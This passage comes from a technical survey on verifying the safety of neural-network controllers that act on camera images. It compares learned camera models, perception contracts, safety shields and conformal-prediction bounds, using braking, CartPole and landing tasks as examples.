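An image can look right and still change the policy's action, for example if the pole is slightly out of place. In the first version, adding the second error gave a 9% to 24% lower statistical bound on how far runs with the model stray from runs with the camera. Adding this error also ties the camera model to one policy, so a retrained policy would probably need a new one.

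Geng and colleagues compared their model with a GAN, using the same verifier and the same boxes of starting states. Their model, which has no latents, gave reachable sets that were 2 to 637 times smaller. The calculated range for the margin by which a run meets its requirement was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The size of this advantage depends on how far the GAN's latents may vary. In the first version they ranged over ±0.8, which Katz and colleagues had chosen for a different generator.

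Even without latents, bounding the camera model and the policy causes most of the excess width of the reachable sets. Geng and colleagues found that these two networks caused 67% to 78% of the excess on average, depending on the task, and the law of motion caused the rest. The networks' share was 36% to 62% for starting boxes 1% as wide as the whole starting region, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. Splitting a box therefore mainly tightens the bounds on the networks.

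The choice of verifier mattered a great deal. In the revision, Geng and colleagues gave each method 400 seconds for tasks with two state variables and 800 seconds for those with four. These shares of the starting region were still unknown at the end:

| Task | Plain interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 2 variables | 27.49% | 0.94% |
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 100% | 22.68% |
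| CartPole, 4 variables | 100% | 27.46% |
| Braking, 4 variables | 89.11% | 87.21% |

Interval bounds are faster to calculate than linear bounds. On CartPole they allowed over 132,000 checks, compared with about 14,500 for linear bounds, but none of the interval checks produced a proof. The first version of the work used a third kind of verifier, based on the sets of weighted directions that VideoStar also uses. That verifier took 1.5 to 3.5 hours per task on 64 processor cores for runs of 20 steps.

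### Choosing which variable to split

With two state variables, a verifier can split a box that it can't decide into four smaller boxes by halving both ranges. With four variables, halving every range creates 16. Halving only one range creates just two, but the verifier then needs a rule for choosing which variable to split.

The obvious rules for choosing which variable to split, based on its effect on the requirement or on the current action, can work badly when the camera doesn't show everything. CartPole's requirement concerns the angle of the pole, and the cart's speed has almost no direct effect on that angle. The speed also has no effect on the current action, because a single frame doesn't show it. These rules will therefore hardly ever split the cart's speed. But the speed determines where the cart is in later frames, and an uncertain position makes those frames and the resulting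 actions uncertain.

Geng and colleagues use simulated runs to score each variable by how far it makes the policy's actions diverge, and then halve the variable with the highest score. After 800 seconds, the unknown shares were:

| What the verifier halves | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| All four variables | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The variable with the widest range | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| The variable that most affects the requirement | 63.36% | 60.96% |
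| The variable that most affects the current action | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| The variable that most affects actions over the run | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The new rule split the cart's speed in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the rule based on the requirement. On CartPole, the unknown share was 21.88% when every variable was halved, 17.94% when the widest variable was split, and 8.18% with the new rule. On the braking task, more than half of the starting region stayed unknown. Two of that task's four variables, the strength of the brakes and the deceleration without braking, appear in no image.

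### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues also use latents, but give them a meaning. Their camera model for colour frames from a driving simulator has one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 drives, each with the sun at a fixed height, and trained the model on the images and the true sun heights. A proof for the whole latent range then covers every sun height in that range, at least as the model renders it.

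Only the state goes through the layers that build the image. The latent enters near the end, where it rescales and shifts whole layers of the image. This design is meant to let the sun brighten or tint the scene without moving the car. It may also make effects that change shapes, such as lengthening shadows, hard to reproduce.

Akinwande and colleagues' colour model has 28,591 parameters, while Cai and colleagues' colour GAN has 3.86 million. On frames kept out of training, the new model had a typical pixel error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. The comparison is probably biased towards the new model, because it received the true sun height for every frame, whereas the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The GAN was also trained on a different, unpublished set of images.

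Unlike Geng and colleagues, they train the camera model on images alone and never adjust it to the policy. Their verification procedure handles each cell of the braking grid separately and stops as soon as one method settles it:

1. Simulate 5,000 runs from the cell. If one ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. Follow the cell forward step by step with linear bounds, until the car has certainly stopped or might have collided.
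3. Tune the bounds, and divide the cell into smaller ones where needed. The limit was 36 smaller cells, except for three grey cells that were divided into 144.
4. Unroll several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. Work backwards from the collision. Calculate which states could still lead to one in the remaining time, and check that the forward set contains none of them.

The forward calculation never rounds to a shared grid, so rounding does not move a slow car 0.6 metres closer at every step. The forward set grows looser over a long run, and the backward calculation helps by letting the forward one stop halfway, before the set is at its loosest.

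Akinwande and colleagues applied the procedure to Cai and colleagues' grey GAN with its original policy, and to their own colour model. The policy decides 20 times a second in both cases:

| What settled the cell | Grey frames, GAN | Colour frames, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation found a collision | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tuning and division | 551 | 156 |
| Unrolling | 3 | 0 |
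| Backward calculation | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Still open | 0 | 1,825 |

All 10,000 grey cells now have an answer, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left open. The work took 1,043 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU, about 1,030 of them on the cells that had been open. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 hours. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues give that figure for a policy that decides ten times a second.

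On colour frames, the procedure settled 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet tried 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells are as hard as they were on grey frames.

Unrolling, the main tool of the earlier work, settled only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why. One reason may be that unrolling was tried only on cells that methods needing less computation had failed to settle. They also do not claim that their bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them, so these are not proofs in the strictest sense.

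### The cost of attention layers

Many recent image networks contain attention layers, which let each part of an image influence how the network processes every other part. These layers multiply variables together, and the bounds on a product become loose when both factors are uncertain. Cai and colleagues tested a version of the braking system that makes ten decisions a second and has attention layers in both the camera model and the policy. They proved 5,707 cells safe, almost as many as for the version without attention, but the computing time rose from 374 to 3,609 hours.

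For their colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention-based network that estimates the distance with a simpler convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They then measured what this had saved them, by checking three such networks on the same camera model for about 10 GPU-hours each:

| Network that estimates the distance | Parameters | Cells proved | Time per cell | Average error |
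|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 min | 0.166 m |

At the same size, attention roughly doubled the time per cell without improving accuracy. The large attention network was more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one but took about twelve times as long per cell. The colour result thus applies to a less accurate network than the one in the original benchmark.

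### What the latent range covers

Geng and colleagues argue that latents make verification harder. A GAN uses latents to vary its images, but verification requires knowing exactly which images belong to a state. The latents also have no physical meaning, so nobody can say how wide their range should be. Akinwande and colleagues accept the point about range but object that a model without latents leaves out the variation that makes camera systems hard to verify.

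A learned camera model without latents can make the solver miss an unsafe case. The policy from the previous section adds up the brightness of a row of pixels. Suppose it brakes when the total is at least 12, and that half of the training frames show a white lorry with brightness 1 and half a dark one with brightness 0.3. A lorry between 20 and 21 metres away covers 23.8 to 25 pixels of the row. A model without latents that minimises the squared pixel error will produce the average, a grey lorry with brightness 0.65. The total is then between 15.5 and 16.3, so the solver returns Unsat. But for the dark lorry the total is at most 7.5, and the policy coasts. A latent for brightness would reveal this, as the variable c did in the previous section.

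Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone. This is accurate for a task like CartPole, where the simulator draws one picture for each state, so they get tight bounds there without losing accuracy. They acknowledge that the model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

A model can also have latents and still leave out nearly all the variation. Cai and colleagues list a standard normal distribution for the latents of their braking GAN, but let each latent vary by only ±0.01 during verification. Four latents drawn at random from that distribution would all fall in this range about four times in a billion. The complete result on grey frames uses the same range, so although it is an impressive result about the closed loop, it covers hardly more variation than a model without latents would.

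The sun's height avoids this problem because its range has a plain meaning. However, the proof covers only changes in the sun's height, not rain or other traffic. It is also stricter than necessary because it allows the height to change arbitrarily at every step, even from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This can cause false alarms, but it can't make an Unsat answer wrong. Keeping the sun still during a run would require treating its height as another state variable.

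*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents each driving image only by eight latent numbers, which a trained encoder computes. The method groups these latents by the control action associated with each image. None of the eight numbers stands for distance or speed, so a constraint on the state cannot be translated directly into a constraint on the latents.

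### More state variables bring the boxes back

With a learned camera model, the verifier does not have to split the pixel inputs, but it still has to split the state space into cells. The runway and braking systems have only two state variables each. With 100 cells per axis, two variables give 10⁴ cells and four give 10⁸. At the average GPU time per cell of the grey braking result, 10⁸ cells would take about 10 million GPU-hours, or 1,200 years on one GPU. Cai and colleagues also warn that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two dimensions.

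Dividing the starting region only where necessary makes a large difference. On the four-variable version of CartPole, Geng and colleagues settled more than 90% of the region with fewer than 12,000 checks. On their braking task, which also has four variables, a similar number of checks settled less than half. The number of checks needed therefore depends on more than the number of variables, but after two more variables were added to the braking task, even the best splitting rule could not solve it within the time limit.

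Video would add more variables. Every policy in this section receives one frame at a time, and the braking policy gets the car's speed from a separate sensor. If a policy instead inferred speed from four stacked frames, the camera model would have to render all four, so it would need the distance at each of four moments. With the current speed, that makes five variables, although the current distance and speed describe the car completely. The law of motion rules out most combinations of the five, but a plain grid with 100 cells per axis would still have 10¹⁰ cells.

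## Checking safety through a few estimated quantities

A learned camera model keeps the image network inside the query, which can make the check very slow. One can instead leave the image network out of the proof. The network estimates a few quantities from each frame, such as the distance to a lorry, and the solver only has to check what the car does with those numbers. The argument has two premises:

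- Accuracy: the estimate is always within ε of the true value.
- Control: the car stays safe under every error of up to ε.

If both are true, the system is safe, however large the image network is.

A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the estimated distance can be wrong by ε = 2 metres, an estimate of 27 may mean a true distance of 25, so the brakes must come on by the time the estimate reaches 27. With d for the true distance and e for the error, the query looks for a car that is already too close but has not started to brake:

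∃ d, e: −2 ≤ e ≤ 2 ∧ d + e ≥ 27 ∧ d < 25

The answer is Unsat, because d is at least 27 − 2 = 25. The query has two variables and no pixels. However, when the estimate is 2 metres too short, the car brakes at a true distance of 29 metres, 4 metres earlier than it has to.

Every estimated quantity needs its own error limit. If the true speed could be 22 m/s when the estimate is 20, stopping could take 22² / 16 = 30.25 metres, and the brakes would have to come on at 32.25 metres. Speed is especially hard to estimate from video. If two distance estimates are each off by up to 2 metres, the change in distance can be off by 4 metres. With frames a tenth of a second apart, that makes the speed estimate off by 40 m/s. Using frames two seconds apart reduces the error to 2 m/s, but gives only the average speed over that interval. A separate speed sensor, like the one in the emergency-braking system,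 avoids the problem.

### A monitor between the policy and the machine

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument during training, when a policy makes most of its mistakes. The policy receives the whole image and learns by trial and error as usual. An object detector estimates the positions of the hazards from the same image, and a monitor acts as a shield, using these estimates to check each action before the machine carries it out. If the monitor rejects the action, the program replaces it with a random one that the monitor accepts.

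One of their examples is a vehicle that must not hit a fixed obstacle. Let d be the gap, ε the largest error in it, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time until the next decision. The monitor accepts an acceleration a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

The right-hand side is 2B times the sum of the distance covered before the next decision and the distance needed to stop after it. For the car above, with a decision every tenth of a second, full braking (a = −8) gives the 27 metres already calculated. Coasting (a = 0) requires an estimate above 29 metres, because the car travels another 2 metres before the next decision. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires just over 29.5 metres.

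Hunt and colleagues prove the control premise with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The proof uses an invariant, a condition J that holds in every permitted starting state, holds only in safe states, and still holds after any accepted action and the motion that follows it. For the car, J requires the gap minus ε to exceed the stopping distance. As with k-induction, the proof covers runs of any length. It also covers every policy, including an untrained one that acts at random, because the formula contains no policy.

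They tested the method in four simple simulated environments against PPO, the same learning algorithm without a monitor. The figures are medians over at least four training runs:

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
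| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last environment, the reward conflicts with safety. Hitting an obstacle removes it and leaves new messes, which the agent earns reward for cleaning up, so collisions can increase its total reward. Hunt and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without the monitor, it will find the best safe policy with it. Their result covers such cases, but Serrano and Warren's theorem about penalties does not.

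### Replacing the policy with a short program

Another way to establish the control premise is to extract from the policy a program simple enough to verify. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. It starts within 20 degrees of vertical and must stay within 90. From a trained network they obtained the program

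action = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular velocity

A search finds the two numbers by adjusting them at random and keeping changes that bring the program's actions closer to the network's. It compares the actions on states from the program's own runs and heavily penalizes any run that reaches an unsafe state.

A solver then looks for a barrier certificate, a polynomial E of the state that is positive on every unsafe state, is zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. Finding one proves that the pendulum can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. If the solver finds none, the procedure uses the counterexamples to look for further programs. The proof applies to a simplified law of motion, because Zhu and colleagues replace expressions such as sines with polynomial approximations. dReal could check the same conditions with the sines left in.

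A solver could handle a decision tree equally well, because each path through the tree is a list of comparisons, such as "distance below 27 and speed above 18".

The proof about the program does not apply to the network, which may act differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the network choose the action as long as the next state stays within the region where E is at most zero. Otherwise the program takes over, which never happened in their pendulum simulations.

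Both the program and the network here receive the angle and the angular velocity as numbers. A system with a camera would first have to estimate them. The effect of estimation errors on such a program is easy to bound. If the angle is wrong by at most e₁ and the angular velocity by at most e₂, the action changes by at most 12.05e₁ + 5.87e₂. A proof could allow for a change of that size, but it would again need the premise that the estimates are accurate to within those limits. Even if a decision tree tested pixel values directly, there would still be no formula for the set of camera images.

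### One missed lorry

Hunt and colleagues assume the accuracy premise. They call this assumption mild and reasonable for most practical systems, along with those of a correct motion model and a safe starting state. To train the detector, they pasted one picture of each hazard onto one background picture, at random positions and with flips and rotations, and kept the version that did best on 5,000 further images made the same way. This suits simulated scenes where every obstacle looks the same, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy on a road, where lorries vary in appearance.

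The larger problem is that the detector can miss an object altogether. It gives each location a probability that a hazard is centred there, and reports a hazard only where that probability is at least 0.5 and higher than at the neighbouring locations. The monitor checks the action against the reported hazards, so if the only hazard is a lorry that scores 0.49, the monitor accepts every action. No value of ε covers this case, because ε bounds the error in an estimated position, and here there is no estimate.

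A single missed frame can cause a crash. Suppose the lorry is 27 metres away and the estimate is just over 29, an error the monitor allows for. The car may coast, and a tenth of a second later it is 25 metres away, exactly its stopping distance. If the detector misses the lorry in this frame, the car coasts again and starts braking at 23 metres. It then hits the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 23) ≈ 5.7 m/s. If the detector keeps missing the lorry, the policy may never brake.

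A program that tracked objects from frame to frame could bridge such a gap, but the accuracy premise would then have to hold for the tracker. Knowing the exact number of hazards would also help, because a list that was too short would show that a hazard was missing. Hunt and colleagues assume only a known upper limit on the number, so a short list could still be complete.

The zeros in their results suggest that the detector was good enough for these four environments, but they do not prove the premise. Hunt and colleagues write that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging", and suggest applying tools from adversarial robustness to the detector. Such tools mostly cover small boxes around recorded frames, as the Atari certificates did.

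### Error limits that depend on the state

A single ε has to cover the largest possible error, which can make the car brake earlier than necessary. Suppose the car must brake by the time the lorry is 25 metres away, and the estimated distance is always within 5% of the true distance. The error can reach 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so a fixed ε that covers all distances up to 100 metres would make the car brake at an estimate of 30 metres. But when the lorry is 25 metres away, the estimate is at most 26.25 metres, so braking at that estimate is early enough.

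A perception contract states such a limit. It assigns to each true state a set of estimates the perception system may produce. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Yangge Li and colleagues (2023) require two properties, which correspond to the two premises. Conformance means that every actual estimate lies in the set, for every permitted state and environment. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever estimate in the set it receives. The contract has to hold only in states the system can reach, and a crude over-approximation of those states is enough to begin with.

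One can choose the sets by starting from safety. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated lane-keeping car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512-by-256-pixel images, and further steps calculate the car's sideways offset and heading from those markings. A fixed formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

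Hsieh and colleagues divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they used at least 300 simulated images to fit a linear formula that gives the typical estimate and so corrects for any steady bias. An optimiser then calculated how far an estimate can be from this typical value before the car's tracking error, a combination of offset and heading, could grow in the next step. The contract allows every estimate closer than that. Finally, CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, verified the steering code and the law of motion together with the contract, so the control premise is proved for program code as well as for equations.

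Hsieh and colleagues measured accuracy on further simulated images. In several of the smallest cells, over 90% of the estimates fell within the contract. In others almost none did, mainly where the tracking error is already close to zero, because almost any mistake in the estimate makes it grow. The proof does not cover a car passing through those cells. They argue, plausibly, that the low accuracy matters little when the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. Similar failures occur where a sideways offset and a heading in the opposite direction cancel out, and for these they propose finding a better invariant.

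Li and colleagues instead sample estimates under many conditions and fit a contract wide enough to include a chosen share of them. They then calculate the reachable set with this contract in place of the camera and network. If the set crosses the safety limits, they divide the starting region and drop the lighting conditions in which the estimates are worst. They repeat this until the system is safe under the contract or a starting region turns out to be unsafe.

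They applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. Both used the actual perception code on simulated images:

| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract in test flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
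| Safe test flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe test flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

This method handles far more state variables than the runway and braking checks with learned camera models, and Li and colleagues say that both perception systems are far beyond what neural-network verifiers can handle. It also found a hard-to-guess danger. In ordinary daylight, glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway from the network, although the same angles helped in dim light.

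But the contract is designed to include only 90% of the landing estimates and 70% of the drone's, so the accuracy premise is false here. Wider sets would include more estimates but also enlarge the reachable set. In the 30 test landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates broke the contract. All 30 landings were safe, though one left the calculated reachable set. The reachable-set calculation proves that a landing is safe if every estimate meets the contract, but the test landings averaged about 14 violations each, so the evidence that they are safe comes from the test flights.

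Both teams treat the share of estimates within the contract as a statistical result about the conditions they sampled. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the system is safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still describes validating conformance empirically on input-output pairs, because the perception system depends on its environment in complex ways.

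### Probabilities for changing conditions

If some estimates will always be wrong, the model can include how often they occur. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of a taxiway. For each true state, they count how often the network produces each estimate on a set of labelled images. They count bright and dark images separately because the network gets the heading right on 91.25% of the bright ones but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

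These counts, together with the steering rule and the law of motion, give the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. Watson and colleagues use a coarse grid of states so that the program PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

A scenario is one condition that lasts a fixed number of steps, here 20. Its summary consists of b, the probability of an error from each starting state, and A, the probabilities of reaching each other state without an error. For two scenarios in a row, the probability of an error is

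b₁ + A₁b₂

since the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. PRISM has to analyse each scenario only once, and the results then combine in any order. The summaries for both lighting conditions took 80 seconds in total.

If the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, the worst-case probabilities of an error over 40 steps are:

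| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

Earlier work would have given the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

When nobody knows the order or number of scenarios in advance, Watson and colleagues use a looser rule. They look for a condition on the starting probabilities under which every scenario fails with probability at most p and, if no error occurs, leaves the condition true for the next scenario. Z3 can check both requirements. Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5%, for example, the limit for ten scenarios is about 40%.

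The model draws a new estimate at every step, so a mistake in one frame doesn't make one in the next more likely, but real mistakes often persist. Suppose a detector misses the lorry in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, it misses ten frames in a row in one approach out of ten billion. But if one lorry in ten is grey and the detector never detects grey lorries, it misses ten frames in a row in one approach out of ten. Both detectors would produce the same table of counts. Separate scenarios solve this problem for lighting, and would solve it for colour if somebody thought to collect images of grey lorries.

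### Safety functions learned from pixels

All these methods require somebody to name the quantities that matter and to know how they change. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed to need neither. An encoder compresses each 64-by-64 colour image into a short list of numbers. This list is also called a latent state, but here the term means a summary of an image, not an extra input to a camera model. Other networks learn to predict the next summary from the current one and the action, and to tell safe summaries from unsafe ones. The safety labels come from a detector that reports violations during training.

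A further network then learns a function B of the summary, much like Zhu and colleagues' barrier certificate with the signs reversed. B should be positive on safe summaries and negative on unsafe ones, and under the policy it should satisfy

B(next) − B(now) + α·B(next) > 0

If α is positive, this means B(next) is greater than B(now)/(1 + α), so if B is positive now, it stays positive at the next step. Zhan and colleagues train B and the policy together and penalise every sampled summary that breaks one of the conditions.

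They tested the method on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that move among hazards. On all six, the trained policies committed fewer violations than those of two earlier image-based methods, LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC. The method also had fewer violations during training on all but one task, and its rewards were mostly similar or better. It needs neither a map of the hazards nor a law of motion.

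Zhu and colleagues' solver proves that the conditions hold for every state in a region. Zhan and colleagues' training only encourages the conditions on samples, and only for the average next summary, so it does not prove that they hold. Zhan and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee and that violations are unavoidable with a single forward-facing camera. They add that the learned model may confuse safe images with unsafe ones.

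A verifier could in principle check the conditions on B for a whole box of summaries, since the networks involved have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels. But an Unsat answer would apply only to the summaries. If an obstacle beside the robot has never been in view, the images, the summary and the value of B are the same as if it were absent. Engineers can measure the error in an estimated distance by comparing it with the true distance, but they can't check a number in a learned summary this way because it has no true physical value.

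## How far a proof about a model covers the real camera

An Unsat answer about a camera model covers the images that the model produces from states in U. Carrying the proof over to a real car takes one more premise. Let e stand for everything besides the state that affects the frame, such as weather, paint and other traffic. The premise is

for every s in U and every e, there is a z in Z such that policy(camera(s, e)) = policy(g(s, z))

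The premise is that whatever the policy does on a real frame, it also does on some generated image of the same state. If a real frame made the policy coast too close to the lorry, a generated image would too, and the solver would have found it. The generated images don't have to match real frames pixel by pixel. But if the premise fails in even one real situation, such as when a lorry's mirrored back reflects empty road, the proof doesn't cover that situation, and the car may crash in it.

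Arguments that rely on estimated quantities have the same gap, because their assumption that the estimates are accurate also has to hold on every real frame. No verifier can check either assumption, because nobody has a formula for the real camera. Researchers can only measure how well the model and the camera agree on samples.

### Average scores for images

The usual measurements compare images. The root mean square error (RMSE) averages the squared differences between pixels and takes the square root. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. Akinwande and colleagues report both for frames kept out of training:

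| Camera model | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, the small network trained to copy a GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, their largest model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking in grey, GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking in grey, their model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking in colour, GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking in colour, their model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

These scores are averages, whereas a proof needs a limit that holds for every frame. Suppose a distant lorry fills 2 by 2 pixels of a 32-by-32 frame and the camera model leaves it out. If those four pixels are off by the full range from 0 to 1 and the rest are exact, the RMSE is √(4/1,024) ≈ 0.06. That is about half the best braking score in the table, so this frame would lower the average error even though the lorry is missing.

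Averaging over frames hides rare failures in the same way. If one frame in a thousand were wrong by 1 at every pixel, an RMSE of 0.118 over all pixels and frames would rise only to 0.122.

With a guaranteed limit on the pixel error, a verifier could put a pixel box of that radius around every generated image. But 0.118 is about 30 brightness steps, and most of the Atari certificates used a radius of one step.

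Verification of a model can also be complete even if the model is not a good likeness. The grey braking result gives an answer for all 10,000 cells, using the GAN with an SSIM of 0.449. Akinwande and colleagues write that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the driving scene but lose its structure.

The researchers who build camera models acknowledge the gap. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. Their frames also come from a driving simulator, which itself differs from a real road. Cai and colleagues claim only that their work goes beyond simulation and testing. The 2026 revision of Geng and colleagues' work on models without latents compares actions and whole runs as well as images. Those comparisons are closer to what the premise requires, but they are still measurements on samples.

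### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns such measurements into a limit with a known failure rate. Start the car in a random state, run it once with the real camera and once with the camera model, and record the discrepancy, meaning the largest difference between the two runs at any moment. Repeat this for k random starts, which are called the calibration runs. For a failure rate α, sort the k discrepancies from smallest to largest and take the one with rank

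r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the limit is the 95th smallest discrepancy.

If nothing distinguishes a new run from the 99 others, its discrepancy is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 runs. It exceeds the limit only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. This argument works for networks of any size and errors with any distribution.

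Suppose the limit is 0.8 metres, and a verifier has proved that with the camera model the car always stops at least 2 metres short of the lorry. In a new run with the real camera, the car will stop at least 1.2 metres short with a probability of at least 95%. If the proof had left a margin of only 0.5 metres, it would not show that the real car stops in time, because the real car might be 0.8 metres closer to the lorry than the modelled one.

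Lower failure rates require more calibration runs. For a 5% failure rate, the formula gives a rank above k with 18 runs or fewer, so there is no limit. With 19 runs, the limit is the largest discrepancy. A failure rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 runs, and one in a million takes 999,999. The stated rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Across sets of 99 runs, the true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

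The counting argument fails if the new run differs systematically from the calibration runs. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Calibrating on dry days and then driving in rain violates this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as further causes, and recommends recalibration in long deployments.

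Even when the condition holds, the failures may not be spread evenly. If one approach in fifty involves a dark lorry and the car hits it every time, all of those crashes can fall within the 5% allowance. A proof over a range of brightness values would have to cover the dark lorry, however rare it is.

### Failure rates per frame and per run

A failure rate means little without its unit. The braking runs that Akinwande and colleagues verify last up to 238 decisions, or 11.9 seconds. Suppose a perception network's estimate falls outside its error limit with a probability of 0.1% at each frame. The chance that this happens at least once in a run depends on how the errors cluster:

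| How the errors occur | Runs with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 23.8% |
| Independently of each other | 21.2% |
| On every frame of a few runs | 0.1% |

Without knowing how they cluster, we can say only that the chance is at most 238 × 0.1% = 23.8%. For an hour's drive at 20 frames a second, the same calculation gives 7,200%, which is over 100% and so puts no limit on the chance.

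Reaching 5% per run this way would require a rate of about 0.021% per frame, and a conformal limit at that rate needs at least 4,759 calibration frames. Those frames would have to come from thousands of runs, because neighbouring frames from one run are too similar to count as separate samples. If each run instead gets a single score, its largest discrepancy, 19 runs are enough for 5%. Ward and colleagues use one score per run for this reason, and point out that only the runs then have to be exchangeable, not the moments within them.

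A limit that holds in 95% of runs can still be exceeded too often for the application. A car that makes 1,000 such approaches could exceed it in about 50, although that doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

### Small policies that imitate a large one

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction without a camera model. It trains small networks, which take the state as input, to imitate a policy that takes images. An ordinary verifier computes the reachable set for the small networks, and a conformal bound on their difference from the image policy is then used to widen that set.

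Training aims to reduce the average squared difference between the two policies' actions and to keep the small network from changing its action sharply when the state changes slightly, which tightens the verifier's bounds. A single small network may not imitate the image policy well everywhere, so Geng and colleagues use four for the pendulum and the cart-pole, and ten for the car that must climb a hill. If the conformal limit is too large in some part of the starting region, the procedure divides that part and trains new networks for it.

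Two methods measure the difference. The trajectory method compares the states along two runs from the same start and widens the final reachable set. The action method compares the two policies' actions and widens the range of actions at every step.

Geng and colleagues calculated separate limits for 64 parts of the pendulum's starting region, 72 for the hill and 625 for the cart-pole. They used 60 runs per part and α = 5%, so each limit is the 58th smallest of 60 discrepancies. The requirement concerned the end of the run, for example that the car be far enough up the hill after 60 steps. To estimate the truth, they simulated ten runs from each cell of a fine grid and called the cell safe if all ten succeeded. The methods confirmed these shares of the safe cells:

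| Task | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory method | Action method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Hill | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

At least 97.9% of the cells that the methods declared safe were safe according to the simulations, so the errors stayed below the permitted 5%. The first column gives results for applying statistics directly to runs of the image policy, without small networks or a verifier. This alone confirms between about half and two thirds of the safe cells, which suggests that verification contributes less here than the statistics do. The action method does worse on two tasks, probably because the verifier has to allow for the largest difference in actions at every step.

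The theorem in *Bridging Dimensions* is stronger than the calibration supports. Under the theorem, the widened set contains the runs from every start in the region with 95% probability. But a conformal limit covers only one run from a random start. About 5% of the starts can exceed it, so the set of all runs may well extend beyond the widened set. Geng and colleagues mention a related limitation, that random sampling from a fixed distribution weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

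### What the conformal limit costs

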